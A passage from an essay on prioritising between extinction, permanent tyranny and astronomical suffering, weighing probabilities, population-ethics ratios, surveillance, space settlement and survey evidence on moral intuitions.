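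An indifferent regime could also spread natural suffering, for instance by stocking other planets with wildlife. Baumann counts omissions as well as actions as sources of s-risks, so a government could even be responsible for natural suffering that it did not start but could easily have prevented.

Conflict can also cause severe suffering without sadism. Suppose two states each control millions of digital minds, and one threatens to torture the minds it controls unless the other surrenders. The threat works only if the other state cares about those minds and believes the first would carry it out. If the other state refuses, the first may torture them to make its next threat more credible, even though it would rather not. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent leaders are more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, but ordinary leaders could also feel compelled to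 carry out such a threat.

A tyranny that controlled the whole world would have fewer opponents to threaten, so suffering from conflict would be less likely, although the rulers' own cruelty would be harder to stop. The danger from conflict would be greatest while the tyranny was still trying to defeat its rivals, or if its officials later split into factions that each controlled large numbers of minds.

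Severe suffering is also not inevitable under indifferent rulers. They would have no practical reason to prefer digital workers that suffer if workers that didn't suffer did the job equally well.

### A long chain and many alternatives

Tyranny would cause astronomical suffering only if several uncertain events all happened, which is a reason to doubt that it will. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of a permanent world tyranny this century at 0.3 per cent. If there is then a 20 per cent chance that it extends to vastly more beings, and a 20 per cent chance that those beings suffer severely, the overall chance is about one in 8,000. The two 20 per cent figures are invented, but doubling both would raise the overall chance only to about one in 2,000.

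This calculation depends on its assumptions about how the links affect each other. AI that could make a regime permanent might also enable it to create digital minds and settle space. If that raised the chance of the regime extending to more beings from 20 to 60 per cent, the overall probability would be about one in 2,800. But the overall probability would be lower if the ruler feared distant colonies or bred contented subjects.

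People who work on s-risks also reply that astronomical suffering could arise in many unrelated ways, so the total risk could be considerable even if each scenario is improbable. If there were fifty independent scenarios, each with a one in a thousand chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 5 per cent. Baumann's typology partly supports this reply, since computer programs that suffer in a free economy and wildlife on other planets have very different causes from a dictator's torture chambers.

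However, the scenarios are unlikely to be fully independent, because nearly all of them require digital minds that can feel, large-scale space settlement, or both. If all fifty depended on the same development, and that development had only a 1 per cent chance of happening, their combined risk could not exceed 1 per cent.

The reply also makes tyranny seem less important as a cause. If the total risk is 5 per cent and the risk from permanent tyranny is one in 2,800, tyranny accounts for less than a hundredth of the total. Someone who accepts the reply therefore has reason to worry about s-risks but no particular reason to focus on dictators.

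Tyranny might matter more because of its effect on the other routes. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) counts anything that would make s-risks more likely or more severe as a risk factor. Baumann's factors include advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, inadequate security and law enforcement, and values that diverge sharply between groups.

A world tyranny would make some of these factors worse and others better. Its subjects could not easily organise to prevent s-risks, and nobody would police its rulers. But its police might stop a private sadist from running a torture simulation at home, and a population with a single ideology would have fewer groups in violent conflict. How much tyranny matters as a risk factor depends heavily on how likely it is. If tyranny raised the overall chance of astronomical suffering from all other causes from 5 to 20 per cent,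 a 0.3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny would add about 0.05 percentage points to the total risk, while a 5 per cent chance would add 0.75 percentage points.

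## What the distinctions change in setting priorities

Someone who wants to protect the long-term future can try to prevent extinction, permanent dystopia or astronomical suffering. Some measures advance all three aims, but others advance one and hinder another, and people who disagree about which outcome is worst will disagree about whether to take those measures.

In his talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel argues that s-risks don't take priority over everything else just because they are the worst risks. He accepts that they are the worst in scope and severity, because he defined them that way. But he thinks it is false, on nearly any moral view, that the best thing to do is always to prevent the worst risks. He says he isn't claiming that anyone has made the argument he rejects.

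The argument leaves out how likely a risk is, how much anyone can do about it (tractability) and how few people are already working on it (neglectedness). Suppose one danger would do 10,000 units of harm and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, while a milder danger would do 100 units and has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected harm is 0.1 units from the graver danger and 1 unit from the milder one. If the same money could reduce either risk by a tenth, it would do ten times as much good against the milder danger. But if hundreds of people already worked on the milder danger and nobody on the graver one, there might be cheap, untried ways to reduce the graver risk.

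Daniel thinks s-risks do fairly well on these criteria. He argues that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people who worry about AI already take seriously. This argument is incomplete, because an AI could kill everyone even if machines can't feel, whereas most of his scenarios require machines that can. On tractability, he claims only that some current work on AI safety and policy also reduces s-risks. His case is strongest on neglectedness. In 2017 he knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that explicitly focused on s-risks, and Baumann names only two groups with that focus.

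### Two ratios

People who agree on all these facts may still set different priorities because they value the future differently. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus traces much of this disagreement to two ratios. The normative ratio is how much more someone cares about reducing bad things than about increasing good ones. The expected ratio compares the good and bad they expect the future to contain. For a utilitarian, the good and bad things are happiness and suffering, but most people would also count things like knowledge, love and injustice.

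Althaus suggests estimating the normative ratio with thought experiments. In one, respondents imagine a new world where X people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely, and they give the smallest X at which the world would be worth creating. Someone who answers 10,000 requires a hundred flourishing lives to make up for each terrible one, which suggests a ratio of about 100 to 1.

Baumann expresses both ratios as suffering to happiness so they can be multiplied. If the product is more than 1, the suffering a person expects outweighs the happiness by their own values, so they should think the future worse than extinction.

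An optimistic classical utilitarian might give suffering and happiness equal weight and expect 1 unit of suffering for every 1,000 units of happiness. Multiplying the relative weight of suffering by the expected ratio of suffering to happiness gives 1 × 1/1,000, or 0.001. If humanity survives, the future is worth 1,000 − 1, or 999 units, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 10 units. Abolishing all future suffering would add at most 1 unit. This utilitarian therefore has good reason to concentrate on preventing extinction.

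A pessimist with a suffering-focused ethics might weight suffering at 100 and expect 100 units of it for every 1,000 units of happiness. The weight times the ratio of suffering to happiness is 100 × 1/10, or 10, and the future is worth 1,000 − 10,000, or −9,000 units. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would lower the expected value by 90 units, while reducing future suffering by 1 per cent would raise it by up to 100.

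A high weight on suffering does not produce this result by itself. If the pessimist kept the weight of 100 but accepted the utilitarian's forecast, the product would be 0.1 and the future would be worth 900 units. One more percentage point of survival would then add 9 units, and reducing suffering by a tenth would add up to 10. The pessimist would want humanity to survive, but might still work on s-risks if reducing suffering by a tenth were easier than adding a percentage point of survival. The product shows whether survival is good or bad in expectation, but choosing between projects also requires estimating what each can achieve.

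A single normative ratio may not describe anyone's values accurately. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression in return for one hour of flourishing. If "many years" means ten, she weights torture at about five million times flourishing and depression at less than a hundredth of it. Knutsson objects more fundamentally that the calculation requires happiness and suffering to be measurable on a common scale and in amounts that can be added across people. He doubts that such quantities exist. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2023) describes an argument from plausible principles to the conclusion that no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering of a certain depth. Anyone who accepts this argument has an infinite normative ratio for such suffering, so any nonzero expected amount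 of it makes the product infinite too.

The ratios are also of little use for judging comfortable dystopias, because they don't measure how much better a free future would be. Huxley's World State contains almost no suffering, so its product is close to zero and a future under it looks well worth having. Someone who wants to prevent permanent dystopia must compare the possible futures in which humanity survives, as well as comparing survival with extinction.

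### Measures that serve one aim and hinder another

The likely effects of four measures differ between the three aims:

| Measure | Extinction | Permanent dystopia | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster shelters | Less likely | Slightly more likely, because humanity survives | Slightly more likely, because humanity survives |
| An AI that shuts down after 1,000 years | Little effect | Shorter, if the AI enforces it | Shorter, if the AI causes it |
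| Worldwide surveillance | Less likely | Probably more likely | Depends on who controls it |
| Space settlement | Disputed | Harder to impose on everyone | Probably more likely |

Daniel points out that disaster shelters help humanity survive but, to a first approximation, do not change what the future is like if it does. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. If shelters raised the chance of survival by half a percentage point, and one surviving future in ten contained astronomical suffering, they would raise the chance of such suffering by 0.05 points and the chance of a future without it by 0.45 points. The two ratios determine whether that is a good exchange. The conflict may be smaller than in this example. Althaus notes an argument that much work of this kind affects only how humanity recovers from a disaster,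 not whether it recovers.

Daniel's AI that shuts down after a thousand years has the opposite effect, since it limits long-lasting suffering but does little to prevent extinction. The shutdown could end a tyranny that depended on the AI, but it could also bring down a flourishing civilisation that relied on it. The time limit protects less against suffering if the AI creates digital minds, because minds running a thousand times faster than human brains would experience a million years before the shutdown.

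Surveillance involves a more serious conflict. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million might use such a weapon whatever the penalty, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

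Bostrom argues that a general defence would require extremely reliable policing and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

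A tyrant would also want such a surveillance system. Even if a government built it only for emergencies, it would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and he warns that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. But he also suggests that building the system carefully in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a more dangerous project during a crisis. Engineers might also design the system to work only if several independent parties agreed. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance and regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question.

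Suppose that without such a system there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that with it the chances are 1 and 6 per cent. A free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. With these invented numbers, the expected value depends on what life under the tyranny is like:

| Life under the tyranny | Value of that future | Expected value without the system | Expected value with it |
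|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but unfree | 40 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Grim | 5 | 89.05 | 93.3 |
| Torture on a vast scale | −200 | 87 | 81 |

The system is worth having unless the tyranny's value is below −80. A person who fears Huxley's World State could therefore accept the system, while a person who fears a regime of endless torture should refuse it, even if they agree on every probability. The example favours surveillance because it assumes that the alternative is extinction. Bostrom's hypothesis covers any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so preventing them would usually protect less of the long-term future than preventing extinction.

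Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, opposing tyranny also reduces the risk of destruction. But a fictional character is weak evidence of how common such people are, and Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the benefit would be modest. He thinks that halving the number of willing users of a black-ball technology might reduce this part of the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one user or thousands to cause devastation.

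### Settling space

Many people support space settlement as insurance against extinction, since a disaster on one planet could not then kill everyone. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concludes that settlement could make human annihilation more likely. In a longer article from the same year, Torres uses theories of international relations to argue that settlement would also risk vast suffering through war. Settlers on distant worlds would develop different bodies, beliefs and technologies, and no government could police them all. Each civilisation would have reason to fear an attack and might strike first. Torres concludes that people should delay settlement for as long as possible.

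Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, agrees that any strategy for humanity's future in space should consider s-risks, but finds this "Hobbesian picture" largely unpersuasive. He worries that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space. One reason to doubt the picture is that distance makes both conquest and government harder. A fleet could take thousands of years to reach its target, which might have changed completely by then. But a civilisation that only wanted to destroy a rival would not have to occupy or govern anything.

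If Torres is right about war, people who want to prevent extinction and people who want to prevent suffering should both favour delaying space settlement. If not, their aims may conflict, because peaceful settlers could still cause suffering by spreading wild animals or running sentient programs. People who mainly fear tyranny have a separate reason to favour settlement, since distant colonies would give dissidents somewhere to go.

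Even people who want a vast civilisation could accept delaying space settlement by a thousand years, a millionth of a billion-year future, if the delay made the result noticeably better or safer. A permanent ban would be unacceptable to them because it would forfeit almost everything they hope for. Tomasik expects settlement to increase suffering, but he recommends trying to make a future in space good if it happens, without opposing other people's hopes of going there.

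### Imposing risk for other people's benefit

If settling space turned out well for most beings and terribly for others, the victims would not be the ones who benefited. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that this matters morally, so comparing totals of happiness and suffering is not enough. Imposing a risk on people is harder to justify if the possible harm is extreme, they haven't consented, or someone else benefits. Knutsson finds it especially hard to justify for a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. For example, a driver may be right to put pedestrians at slightly greater risk by speeding to hospital to save a passenger from chronic pain, but would not be right to impose the same risk only to make someone's pleasure more intense.

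Knutsson thinks that trying to fill space with happy people is troubling because future beings can't consent and could suffer in ways worse than anything possible today. The victims of a terrible future would also not be the people who would have enjoyed a good one, since such different histories would contain different people, so nobody could tell the victims that the gamble had been taken for their own sake.

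He concludes that people should generally take measures against extinction only if they also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The deaths in an extinction matter to him as much as any other involuntary deaths, so ten billion are worse than ten million. But he does not think the absence of future happy people is a disaster, any more than a lifeless planet is.

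People who value a large future think the absence of happy lives matters. Baumann describes their view as holding that the vast possibilities of a utopian future can outweigh s-risks. If happy lives are good, a future with trillions of them is much better than an empty one, even though nobody would exist in the empty one to miss them. They can add that Knutsson's principles seem to condemn ordinary parenthood, because every child faces some risk of extreme suffering without having consented to it, and Knutsson suggests that a new person's happiness may be a pure benefit.

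Knutsson has a partial answer, which is that a child who risks a bad life also gets the chance of a good one, whereas the victims and beneficiaries of different long-term futures are different people. Some of the difficulty remains, because parents also make it possible for distant descendants to exist, some of whom may suffer terribly while others flourish.

Survival may also bring more than pure benefits. Stopping a deadly pandemic saves people who already exist and want to live, and their descendants might cure diseases or relieve the suffering of animals. Knutsson grants that saving lives matters, but warns that the survivors and their descendants may go on to suffer or cause harm. Few people think a doctor should hesitate to save a young patient for that reason. His restriction is more convincing against a project that creates a new danger for the sake of a larger population, such as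 a race to settle other planets.

### Measures that serve all three aims

Some measures would satisfy both Knutsson and his critics. Keeping malevolent people out of power would make both a cruel permanent tyranny and a catastrophic war less likely. Preventing war between great powers reduces the risk of extinction and removes one of the main situations in which governments might threaten or torture large numbers of digital minds. Daniel and Althaus both recommend international cooperation partly for this reason. Knutsson suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, which relieves suffering now and makes future aggression less rewarding.

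These priorities can still conflict over how to carry out such measures. A world government might prevent war, but Caplan thinks it would also make a lasting tyranny much more likely. People who fear dystopia should therefore prefer treaties that leave many countries independent. Similarly, AI safety research that stops an AI from killing people may do nothing to prevent digital minds from suffering, and a safeguard against suffering may not save humanity.

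Moral improvement can also divide people. Almost everyone could welcome less sadism and more compassion for all sentient beings. But Knutsson also recommends an attitude of contentment, the view that there are already enough people and that a planet without sentient life is fine as it is. This would reduce the desire to create vast populations, which he sees as an advantage but someone who hopes for a flourishing galaxy would see as a loss.

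Althaus doubts that any one measure would be the most cost-effective way both to prevent extinction and to improve the quality of the future. Measures that serve both goals may therefore be everyone's second choice, but people can still gain by cooperating. For example, AI developers might let a group devoted to reducing suffering add a safeguard against s-risks to their project, using few resources, if the group supported their work against extinction in return. Althaus also suspects that far more possible futures would strike nearly everyone as extremely bad than as extremely good. If so, people with different ideals can more easily work together to avoid the worst futures than to bring about the best.

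### What surveys can and cannot settle

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how widely people share the values behind these disputes. It reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the relevant experiments, participants thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, so they gave suffering more weight than happiness. They also thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, which is closer to the view of those who value a large future than to Knutsson's.

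People who give suffering more weight than happiness can still have very different priorities. In an example from the paper, a world has 1.5 billion unhappy and 1 billion happy people, and forty years later it has 2 billion unhappy and 3 billion happy people. These numbers roughly match the numbers of people in and out of extreme poverty in 1950 and 1990. If each unhappy life counts w times as much as a happy one, the value of the world, in billions of happy lives, changes from 1 − 1.5w to 3 − 2w. The world has improved if w is less than 4 and become worse if w is more than 4. If we know only that someone's w is above 1, we can't tell whether they would say the world has improved.

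Earlier studies suggest how much people's answers depend on the question. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and the fewest minutes of pleasure anyone would accept was 800. When the pleasure was instead spread across many people, with a minute for each, 13 of the 14 said no number of people would be enough. But someone may refuse to hurt a stranger without thinking the result would be worse overall. In a survey by the economist Dean Spears, nearly 75 per cent thought a possible child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to a couple's decision whether to have it, and only 15 per cent thought suffering alone was.

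Other research examined how bad people think extinction is. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only extinction removes the whole future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, studied such judgements among 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped humanity out.

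Schubert and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on the immediate deaths and suffering. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences, or described extinction that involved less direct harm. People found extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future, so their judgements depended on how good the future would be, as the two ratios imply they should.

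These results cannot determine how much weight suffering deserves, since a majority can be wrong about a moral question. Some of the answers also look unreliable. Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred adding new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised its average welfare, although their preference for higher total welfare grew stronger when they were prompted to reflect. Althaus concedes that many people might pull their numbers "out of thin air", but argues that using such numbers systematically is often still better than making the whole decision that way.

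The surveys also don't show whether people would accept a greater risk of permanent tyranny in return for a smaller risk of extinction, or how their answer would change if the tyranny were comfortable rather than cruel. Many of the conflicts depend on this comparison. Schubert and colleagues asked about extinction, near-extinction and utopia, while Caviola and colleagues asked about populations of happy and unhappy people.
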